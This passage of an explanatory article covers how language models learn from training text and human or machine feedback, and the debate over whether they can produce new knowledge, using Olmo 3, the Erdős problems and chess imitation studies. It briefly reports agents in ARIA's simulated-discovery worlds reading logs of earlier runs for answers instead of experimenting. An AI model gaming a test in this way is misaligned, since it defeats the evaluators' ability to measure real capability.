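# How large language models depend on training text and human feedback

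## How text and human judgement go into a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. What it writes depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts in response to examples. Most of those examples originate with people, who wrote the web pages, papers and computer code the model learns from, and who later judged which of its answers were good. This has led to a long dispute over whether such models can produce new knowledge or mainly rearrange what people gave them, and over how well they perform where neither the text nor the judges prepared them. Much of that dispute depends on where the human material enters and how much of it there is.

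### Predicting the next token

Software first splits text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens; *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a study of three open models, gives sizes between 128,000 and 150,000. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the right answer is always at hand, because the text itself shows which token followed. The penalty for one prediction is the loss

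−log p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss comes out in bits. Suppose the text runs "The ship left the harbour", and the model, after the first four words, gave "harbour" a probability of 0.25. The loss is −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits. A probability of 0.5 would have cost 1 bit, and a probability of 0.01 about 6.6 bits. Training averages the loss over a great many tokens and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average, then repeats this across the whole training corpus, the body of text on which the model first learns.

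The same opening can have different endings in different documents, so no model can bring the average loss to zero. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. For example, if "harbour" follows "The ship left the" one time in four, the best prediction gives it a probability of 0.25. The loss measures only how well the model fits the corpus, so the model learns to assign probability to a popular error in the same way as to a fact. *RLP* (2025), which proposes an addition to this method, traces it to Claude Shannon's work of 1951 and describes it as still the standard one.

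To generate text, the system picks a token using the probabilities the model has computed, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It may always pick the most likely token, or it may sample at random from these probabilities, in which case the same model can give different answers to the same question. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples a given sampling method produces.

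### The stages of training

Pretraining produces a base model, which has a command of language and a large stock of facts and skills but does not reliably answer users. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a base model treats an instruction as text to complete, so it may continue a question with more questions of the same kind. Many developers now add midtraining, a shorter run of next-token prediction on selected material rich in mathematics, code and worked questions.

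The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on requests followed by good answers, mostly with the same loss as before. This teaches the model to respond to requests and what form a response should take.

Preference feedback consists of judgements about which of two or more answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers can use these judgements to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods train the language model to favour the kinds of answers that were judged better, which helps with requests that have many acceptable answers and no single correct one.

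Training with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check of correctness, such as a test suite or a proof checker, so no person has to judge each answer. The model attempts a problem many times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed.

After this, the developers usually freeze the weights and deploy the model inside a larger system. Software around the model turns some of its output into searches, database queries or commands, and feeds the results back in as new text. This gives the model information that was not in the corpus and lets it try an action and check the result.

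The sequence of training stages has become conventional. For a fully open model from September 2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists pretraining, midtraining, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. The later stages modify the base model rather than add a filter on top of it. Lin points out that fine-tuning and RLHF change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

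### The size of each input

Little public information exists about the data behind commercial models. The best figures come from fully open projects, which release their training data as well as their weights; *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a recent one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The table compares the counts for InstructGPT with those for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that reasons at length before answering. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's early application of RLHF to a broad range of everyday requests.

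| Stage | Olmo 3 (2025) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens | Began from GPT-3, an existing base model |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens per run | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.25 million examples, most answers from other models | About 13,000 prompts, answers from contractors |
| Preference feedback | 200,000 pairs, a strong model's answer against a weak one's | About 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 answers to each, in order of merit by contractors |
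| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts, scored by automatic checks or a judge model | About 31,000 prompts, scored by a reward model |

Web pages make up 76 per cent of the Olmo 3 corpus, academic documents 14 per cent and code 7 per cent. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together account for 0.04 per cent. The corpus is small by current standards. *Structure Over Scale* lists about 15 trillion tokens for the first Apertus, 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 and 36 trillion for Qwen 3, and NVIDIA used 20 trillion for the much larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

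Training after the base model uses far less data and computing than building it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the later stages of Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the pretraining total, and Ettinger and colleagues spent over 90 per cent of their computing on the base model. At the commercial laboratories, the later stages take a growing share of computing, according to Shankar's *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (2026). A small amount of data can still have a large effect. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, midtraining added less than 2 per cent to the tokens and raised the average score on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8.

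The table's figure of 33,000 for InstructGPT is the number of prompts. Contractors ranked several answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the contractors made at least about 200,000 comparisons, not the few tens of thousands that people often cite. That is at least as many as in the preference data for Olmo 3. The large change since 2022 is in who does the judging and the writing.

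For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. For Olmo 3, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote most of the fine-tuning answers, and no person compared the 200,000 pairs of answers. Ettinger and colleagues paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, and always counted the larger model's answer as better. NVIDIA also used models to produce fine-tuning data. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated roughly 370,000 training conversations on using a computer terminal by working in a live one, and for general chat a reward model picked the best of several machine-written replies.

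### Four kinds of dependence on people

Other models are taking over so much of the work contractors did that calling a language model dependent on human data is no longer very informative. A model can depend on people for the content it learned, the standard used to judge its answers, the checks that separate right answers from wrong ones, and the questions it receives. Each kind of dependence can grow or shrink without the others changing.

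**Content** is the facts, phrasings and methods that a model took from its training text. The model's dependence on that text is easiest to see with events after the text ends. Shankar gave commercial models multiple-choice quizzes on dated events from Wikipedia and looked for the date at which their answers became less accurate. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family was late February 2026. Shankar inferred these dates from the models' answers, and the estimate for Opus 5 differed from the developer's published date by several months. The results still show a limit to the models' knowledge that only search or further training can lift.

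People also shape the training text by selecting it. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and were left with 9.7 billion after filtering and removing duplicates. A small classifier then scored each document by how closely it resembled collections of explanations and chatbot conversations, and the top-scoring documents could appear in the corpus up to seven times. The resulting corpus is not a representative sample of what people write. It also includes text written by machines. More than half of the midtraining tokens for Olmo 3 came from sources that its developers label synthetic, meaning that models or programs wrote or rewrote the text. Such text usually starts from human documents, so it still depends indirectly on human writing.

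**The standard** is whatever makes one answer count as better than another when neither is simply correct. In InstructGPT it came from the contractors, who agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues said that the model followed the stated preferences of these contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, and did not claim that it matched human values in general. In Olmo 3 the standard for preference pairs is a rule that the larger model's answer counts as better. People chose this rule but did not apply it to the answers one by one.

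Comparing preferred answers with weaker ones can teach a model something that the preferred answers alone do not. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter development model to imitate the larger model's answers, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Training on the contrast between those answers and the weaker ones raised it to 72.9. However, nobody has written down the standard that separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and it can have unexpected effects. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the research company Goodfire had traced part of a rise in compliance with harmful requests to individual pairs in the Olmo 3 data, in which the preferred answer leaned towards complying and the rejected one towards refusing.

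**Checks** give a verdict that does not depend on taste. For Olmo 3, an algebra program compares each mathematical answer with a reference answer, a set of tests runs against each piece of code, and short functions check whether a reply met every constraint in the prompt. About four fifths of the reinforcement learning prompts are in these domains. The rest are general chat, where a judge model assigns a score between 0 and 1. That score is a standard in the sense above, even though a machine applies it.

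A person still has to supply the check, but can write a test once and have a computer apply it to any number of answers, including ones the person never imagined. This requires less human judgement than having a person assess each answer. Models can reduce the human role further. For part of the code data, Ettinger and colleagues used models to rewrite each problem and produce both a solution and the tests, then kept the cases in which the solution passed more than 80 per cent of the tests. This procedure would not catch a flaw shared by the solution and the tests.

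**Questions** determine what a model practises and what it works on afterwards. OpenAI's customers and contractors supplied the questions for InstructGPT. The Olmo 3 data draw on real conversations with chatbots and on collections of mathematics problems. The fine-tuning set repeats many problems up to sixteen times with different answers, so its 2.25 million examples contain far fewer distinct questions. Machines have also taken over some of this work. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a language model plays the user in chat training, following strategies that people wrote, such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 2026) presents a small research agent that trained entirely in simulated search environments, on software-generated tasks.

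Software repair shows how content, questions, checks and standards work together. A programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and a test suite determines whether the fix works. The model's knowledge of the programming language is content, learned from code that other people published. The programmer supplies the question, and the test suite is the check, regardless of who wrote it. Preference training may affect how the model explains the fix, but it does not determine whether the tests pass. If there are no tests, the programmer has to judge whether the fix looks right, and the model then depends on a standard instead of a check.

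## What counts as copying, recombining and discovering

A bug fix can pass its tests whether another programmer published it years ago or nobody has written it before. Such cases are common in the dispute over whether language models produce new knowledge, and much of the dispute comes from people using "new" to mean different things.

### Recombiners or sources of new results

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the sceptical view its best-known phrase, "stochastic parrots", and described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to meaning. They argue that training text contains only the form of language, the words without the things and intentions behind them, so a model that learns from it has no access to meaning. On their view, when the model's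 output seems coherent, the reader has supplied the coherence.

Even a system that stitches phrases together will soon produce sentences nobody has written. Bender and colleagues were less concerned with whether the text was new than with bias in web text and who is responsible for what a model writes. They were also describing the models of 2021, which learned almost entirely by predicting text. Developers now train models against tests and proof checkers and connect them to tools, and tools alone can make a large difference. Lin cites an early case in which researchers let the model Codex query genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

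A second sceptical position comes from the social sciences. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) class language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use what others have found out. A market price compresses scattered knowledge about costs and wants into one number, and a model compresses a body of text in a similarly lossy way. They think that reorganising text on this scale could turn up connections no person has seen, and they do not call the result mere copying. But they deny that models have the abilities people use to innovate, such as acting on a changing world, revising beliefs in light of what happens and setting new goals. Two of them, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, restated the position in *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

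Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, adds that a model passes on information that people have already justified. That was a fair description of most uses in 2024. It doesn't fit well when a model writes a new proof and a proof checker confirms it, because the justification is then also new, and anyone can inspect it.

Other people credit models with results. Wouter van Doorn, who works on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, on distances between points in the plane. Zhang's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, says the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan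 called this a genuine conceptual advance. He added that the model had still drawn together ideas already in the mathematical literature. Both points can be true, since people can know every idea behind a result before anyone knows the result itself.

### Six grades of novelty

It is easier to compare these positions after grading outputs by how much of their content already existed.

| Grade | What the output contains | Example |
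|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | A passage from the training corpus, word for word | A standard software licence |
| Paraphrase | The content of a known source in other words | A textbook proof with the symbols changed |
| Recombination | A new arrangement of parts that each occur in the corpus | A sonnet about tax law |
| Undrawn consequence | Something that follows from known premises but that nobody had derived | A proof of an open conjecture |
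| Empirical discovery | A fact that reasoning alone cannot supply, so that someone has to observe it | Whether a new drug lowers blood pressure |
| New concept | An idea that makes it possible to state or ask things that nobody could before | Negative numbers, for people who only count |

The grades describe where the content came from, not how valuable it is. A good recombination can matter more than a newly computed digit of pi. Many outputs fit more than one grade. For example, a proof may use only familiar lemmas and still reach a conclusion that nobody had drawn. It makes sense to grade such an output by the most novel thing in it.

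The philosopher Margaret Boden proposed an older classification in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, which matches recombination. Exploratory creativity finds what an accepted style or set of rules allows, as a composer does with a new fugue, and it includes most undrawn consequences. Transformational creativity changes the rules to allow ideas that the old ones excluded, which is close to the table's new concepts. Boden's scheme has no place for empirical discovery because it deals with how people arrive at ideas, not how they find out whether the ideas are true.

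Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Similarly, a model's result is new to the model if the training corpus did not contain it, and new to the world if nobody had it before. A result that is new to the world is almost always new to the model too, except when it came from unpublished drafts or private conversations that a developer used for training. But a model can also work out a result that was published fifty years ago and is missing from its corpus. A literature search can help show whether a result is new to the world, but showing that it is new to the model requires searching the corpus.

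### Cheap facts and expensive concepts

New facts are easy to produce. The blogger Andy Masley asked Claude how many restaurant avocado toasts would cost as much as renovating Union Station in Washington, and Claude estimated half a billion, with sources for the prices. If knowledge is justified true belief, this was new knowledge, since presumably nobody had believed it before, but a person could have reached the same estimate with two web searches and a division.

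The product of two random ten-digit numbers is a more exact example. There are 9 × 10⁹ ten-digit numbers, which make about 4 × 10¹⁹ different pairs. The Olmo 3 corpus has 5.93 × 10¹² tokens. Even if every token were a separate worked multiplication, the corpus would cover only about one pair in seven million. A model that gives the right product therefore did not copy it, and it did not guess it either, because the product has 19 or 20 digits. In the table's terms, the product is an undrawn consequence and new to the world, but it is unremarkable because a pocket calculator can produce such results.

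Consequences that the training text implies but doesn't state should therefore also be judged by whether a known procedure leads to the answer. Schoolchildren learn such a procedure for multiplication, but for a conjecture that has been open for eighty years, nobody has a procedure they could expect to finish, so somebody has to find a way to settle it. Saying that models "only" derive what was implicit in their data treats these two cases as the same, and the same description would apply to every theorem in mathematics.

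Masley thinks that people who deny that AI creates knowledge really mean that it doesn't create new concepts. He finds it hard to imagine a current model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training text had hinted at them, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that such models will reach full human generality. The claim about concepts is much more serious than the one about facts, and much harder to test, because almost every concept anyone could ask for is already in the training text.

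### The Erdős problems of October 2025

Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered through papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 to search for existing solutions. Their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems for which they found a published solution missing from the site, and ten more with published partial progress.

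Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom, whose site listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom did not know about, and "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post.

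Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. Bloom's account does not support the claim that the model presented the answers as its own. The model supplied references, and Sellke had described the problems as "listed as open". An executive changed this to "unsolved".

Other people had written the proofs, so the mathematics in the output was paraphrase at best. But the match between a listed problem and a forgotten paper was a small, useful new fact. Sawhney and Sellke note that mathematicians had wasted a good deal of effort on problems that someone had already solved.

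Cases from the following months are harder to grade, because the models wrote proofs instead of pointing to papers. At Christmas 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof of Problem 333 as the first of its kind. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine. GPT-5.2 Pro also appeared to solve Problem 397, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that it was a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither result was new, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the model derived the proofs or reproduced them from its training data. In January 2026 Barreto and Liam Price used the same model to solve Problem 728, for which nobody found an earlier proof. That result counts as an undrawn consequence, though a minor one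 provable by known methods.

### A model that stops at 1911

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a test in February 2026 of whether a model can come up with new concepts. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis would count a model that passed as artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for scientific breakthroughs in general.

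Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, predicts that language models will fail the test. Zahavy argues that Einstein cannot have generalised from many observations, because he had very little data that called for a new theory of gravity. He cannot have deduced his axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. That leaves abduction, the invention of a hypothesis to explain something puzzling, and Zahavy argues that language models are structurally incapable of it. The argument about Einstein is persuasive, but the claim about models needs separate evidence, because it is what the test is meant to settle.

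The test is also a little easier than it sounds, because a complete corpus through 1911 would contain many of the ideas needed. By then Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had predicted that the Sun's gravity bends light. Mathematicians had also developed the geometry of curved spaces. The corpus would still lack the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

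The test requires training a model from scratch. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a current model to act as if it were 1911 does not reliably remove its knowledge of what came later. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's own vocabulary, but the model may still have learned the solution in different terms.

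Several people have trained models on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on text from before 1900. He gave it experimental findings such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. Zhang reports that the model once proposed that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Mostly it failed and imitated the style of old physics books. The model also had help from later knowledge. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes reinforcement learning on experimental results that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, and only someone who knows the later history can pick those results out. The lift experiment supplies much of the conceptual step. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*,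 the standard base model's training data also included some text from after 1900, so Hla trained another model on cleaner data.

Other models have later cut-offs. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens. Its cut-off is the closest to the one Hassabis chose. The largest model is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They filtered for anachronisms, but the filter was imperfect, and talkie can give details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

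Even talkie's corpus is less than 5 per cent of the size of Olmo 3's, so a failure by such a model is weak evidence about what a large current model could do with old text. There may not be enough old text to find out. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Success on the test would be strong evidence that a model can form new concepts, but failure would be weak evidence that it can't, because almost none of the thousands of physicists who had the same texts in 1911 would have passed.

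Empirical discovery is easier to test, because an experimenter can invent the facts to be discovered. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, built simulated worlds with hidden rules that a model has to find by running experiments, since no corpus contains them. In early runs, however, some agents could see the logs of previous attempts and sometimes looked there for the answer instead of experimenting.

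### The same grades for people

Most published research recombines existing ideas or works out consequences that no one had yet drawn, such as by applying a known method to a new dataset or using a lemma from one field in another. Theorists depend on other people's observations much as a model does, and Einstein ran no experiment to arrive at general relativity. New concepts are rare and tend to build on earlier ones. A reader who replied to Masley pointed out that negative numbers, the example in the post, developed piece by piece over a long time. If a model's idea can't be a new concept because it has antecedents, then neither can most human ideas.

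A proof that turns out to have been published before is much weaker evidence of reasoning when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. When a mathematician proves something that has been in print since 1977, colleagues usually believe she worked it out herself, because nobody has read more than a small fraction of the literature, whereas a model may have trained on most of it.

### Can anyone refute a claim of machine reasoning?

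Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, builds an argument on this difference. It runs roughly as follows.

1. An output is evidence of reasoning if the training data held nothing like it, and evidence of copying if the data held a near-duplicate.
2. A scientific claim must be open to refutation, which requires that other people can inspect and repeat the work.
3. Commercial developers do not release their training data, they keep changing their models, and reports of discoveries generally leave out the full conversation with the model.
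4. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that such a model reasoned its way to a result, and the claim is not yet a scientific one.

When someone attributes a discovery to AI, Mossel asks for the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model and the transcript. He considers the data the most important and the transcript the easiest to supply.

The third premise is true of the leading commercial models, but the conclusion is too broad. Bloom refuted Weil's claim using only published papers, without any of the four items. Anyone can refute a claim that a result is new to the world by producing an earlier source. Mossel's argument does apply to the narrower claim that the model derived the result rather than recalling it. That claim can't be settled for Problem 397, because it is unknown whether the contest solution was in the training data. Without access to the training data,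 the opposite claim is just as hard to refute, including Mossel's expectation that much of the recent literature already contains ideas that models reused without credit.

Open corpora make it partly possible to check whether a model copied a result. Mossel names IBM's Granite models as an exception to the general secrecy about training data, and Olmo 3 is another. A text search of an open corpus can find a verbatim copy, but it can easily miss the same proof in different notation or another language, as Mossel also concedes. The results that people most want to check, including the disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture, came from closed models.

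A second way to check for copying is to use facts or problems that arose after training ended. If the model has no access to search, its training text cannot have stated the answer explicitly. Models trained only on old text allow a cleaner test. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and gave them 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. For one problem, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a modest achievement, but any text about Roosevelt that leaked into the training data would not explain it. It shows that a model can produce something new to it, even if people had already written it.

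Mossel's demand for transcripts is more convincing. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to word the request as if the problem were easier. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each attempt, and repeated this many times. None of this supplies a mathematical idea, but a reader would need to see the prompts to know that.

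The remaining reply is to use problems that are known to be open, but the Erdős episode shows how unreliable that label can be. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a curated collection of open research problems, had to drop one whose answer was already in the literature. The tally of Erdős problems in *From Solvers to Research* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how often the label is wrong. It lists at least 57 cases in which an AI system worked without significant human help and nobody has found a comparable earlier result, and at least 24 in which someone found one afterwards. Earlier work therefore turned up in about 30 per cent of the cases where none was known at the outset. It may still turn up for some of the 57, since a failed search doesn't prove that no earlier proof exists.

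The risk is smaller for famous problems. Erdős posed the distance conjecture in 1946, and mathematicians generally believed it was true. A published counterexample would have been news, so it is unlikely that one went unnoticed until a model copied it.

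## The argument that a model cannot know more than its data

A model that found a counterexample to Erdős's distance conjecture without copying it still computed it using weights fitted to text that people supplied. Some people conclude that whatever a model works out was already in its data, so it can never know more than people gave it. Some versions of this argument are precise enough to check. One comes from information theory, another concerns what imitation can achieve, and a third uses the statistics of facts missing from a sample. Each proves something true about language models, but needs an extra assumption to show that a model cannot know more than its data.

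### Processing adds no information about the source

Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the number of bits that knowing A saves, on average, when someone has to describe B. It is zero when A and B are independent. Let W be some aspect of the world, X the training data and Y anything a computer produces from X. The data-processing inequality is

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W).

It holds for every procedure, including ones that use random numbers, as long as the procedure has no access to W except through X. Applied to language models, the argument goes like this:

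1. A model has no contact with the world except through its training data.
2. It computes everything it writes from those data.
3. Computation cannot add information about the world.
4. The model therefore cannot know anything that was not in the data.

The argument is strongest when applied to tomorrow's lottery. A draw of six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, and nothing in a corpus collected today depends on which one comes up. So I(X;W) is zero, and I(Y;W) must be zero too. The model's guess has one chance in 13,983,816 of being right, however large the model is and however long it reasons. The same applies to any fact on which the corpus has no bearing.

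The claim about contact is true only of a model working alone. The inequality still holds for a system that receives new facts through prompts, searches or experiments, but X has to include everything the system received.

The more serious problem is the step from "no added information" to "no added knowledge". The number 8,051 is the product of only one pair of primes, 83 and 97. In Shannon's terms, the factors have zero entropy once someone has the number, meaning that no uncertainty about them is left. A number this small is easy to factor. But if the primes have several hundred digits each, no published method for an ordinary computer finds them in a practical time, and widely used encryption relies on this. A person who found the factors would know something that nobody else with the same number knew. The inequality permits this because it deals with what the data determine and ignores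 how much computation it takes to work it out.

### Information for a reasoner with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the problem to an assumption in the classical theory, which measures information for an observer with unlimited computing power. They propose a measure for observers with a time limit. Take all the programs that run within the limit and assign probabilities to possible data, and pick the program P with the smallest value of

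|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits still needed to record the data with the program's help. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the data's epiplexity, and the remaining bits the data's time-bounded entropy. Roughly, epiplexity is the structure that a limited observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that observer.

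Computation alone can increase both quantities. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a much longer string that no fast program can distinguish from true randomness. If a 256-bit seed produces a million-bit output, the output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, but to a fast observer it appears to contain close to a million random bits. The proof assumes that certain functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. The generator creates only noise, and its output has almost no epiplexity, so a reasoner would learn nothing useful from it.

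Experiments with cellular automata show that computation can produce something worth learning. A cellular automaton here is a row of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues started from random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models found the simple pattern almost immediately. They made no progress with rule 30, but with rule 54 they kept improving as training went on, and the rule 54 data had high epiplexity. The three programs that generated the data were almost identical in length and in the amount of computation they used, so how much there is to learn depends heavily on which computation is run.

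AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, started with the rules of chess and no human games, and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so by classical measures of information AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet its trained weights hold megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Training language models with verifiable rewards is a similar approach.

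The order of the data also matters, which is another effect that classical theory rules out. A product is easy to predict from its two prime factors, because multiplication is easy, but the factors are hard to predict from the product. Finzi and colleagues tested a milder version of this by training models on the same chess games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. The position-first format was harder to predict, but models learned more structure from it. After further training, the two groups did equally well on chess puzzles, but the position-first models were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

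These tests are small and artificial, and epiplexity measures only how much structure a model picks up, not whether that structure helps with a given task or is true of anything outside the data. But the work does establish that the data-processing inequality gives no reason to deny that a model can draw conclusions that its data implies but no one has drawn, including answers to questions that no reader of the data could answer.

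### Can an imitator outplay its teachers?

The argument from imitation starts with the training objective. A model that perfectly matched the frequencies in its training text would make good chess moves and blunders as often as people do. It seems to follow that a model trained on people's games can at best play as well as those people.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this argument in *Transcendence*. They assume that several experts answer the same questions and that each answer in the training data comes from an expert picked at random. A model that imitates this data perfectly gets the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's score. If three players find the best move 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the time, the model finds it 50 per cent of the time.

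The proof covers a model that samples from the probabilities it has learned. Developers can also lower the temperature, a setting that shifts probability towards the most likely options, until the model always takes its top choice. Suppose that in some chess position every player plays the best move 40 per cent of the time and each of six worse moves 10 per cent of the time. A model that samples will also play the best move 40 per cent of the time, but one that takes its top choice will play it every time. That model plays the position better than any of the players, without using any idea about chess that they lacked.

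Taking the top choice amounts to holding a vote. If three experts answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right when all three are, or when exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

If three experts answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such experts, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. A training corpus can contain answers from thousands of experts.

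Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, starting with about a billion games and removing those by players above a chosen rating. The training text contained only the moves, not the board or the rules. In games against the chess engine Stockfish, a model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500 when it almost always took its top choice. A model trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500. At ordinary temperature this advantage disappeared, as expected from the proof.

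The improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions, probably those where weak players tend to blunder. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Stronger players also varied less in their choice of moves, so there was less variation for voting to average out. Voting therefore raised the weaker models to a level that some people in the wider pool had already reached, and then stopped helping. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in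 this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not have devised. Since 2024 the larger change has been in training, because a model that practises against an automatic check is not imitating human performance.

### Mistakes that experts share

A majority vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. If the three experts in the example all learned from the same faulty textbook, they will all be right on the same 60 per cent of questions, and so will their majority. Voting can even make the result worse when most voters share an error. If 60 per cent of players make the same bad move in a position, a model that samples its moves will avoid it 40 per cent of the time, but a model that always takes its top choice will play it every time.

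Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether random and consistent errors in training data affect a model differently. The corpus contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent, measured against every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of four sizes gave the correct solution between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 per cent to the false solutions being slightly shorter, so these models had no real preference for either correct or false solutions.

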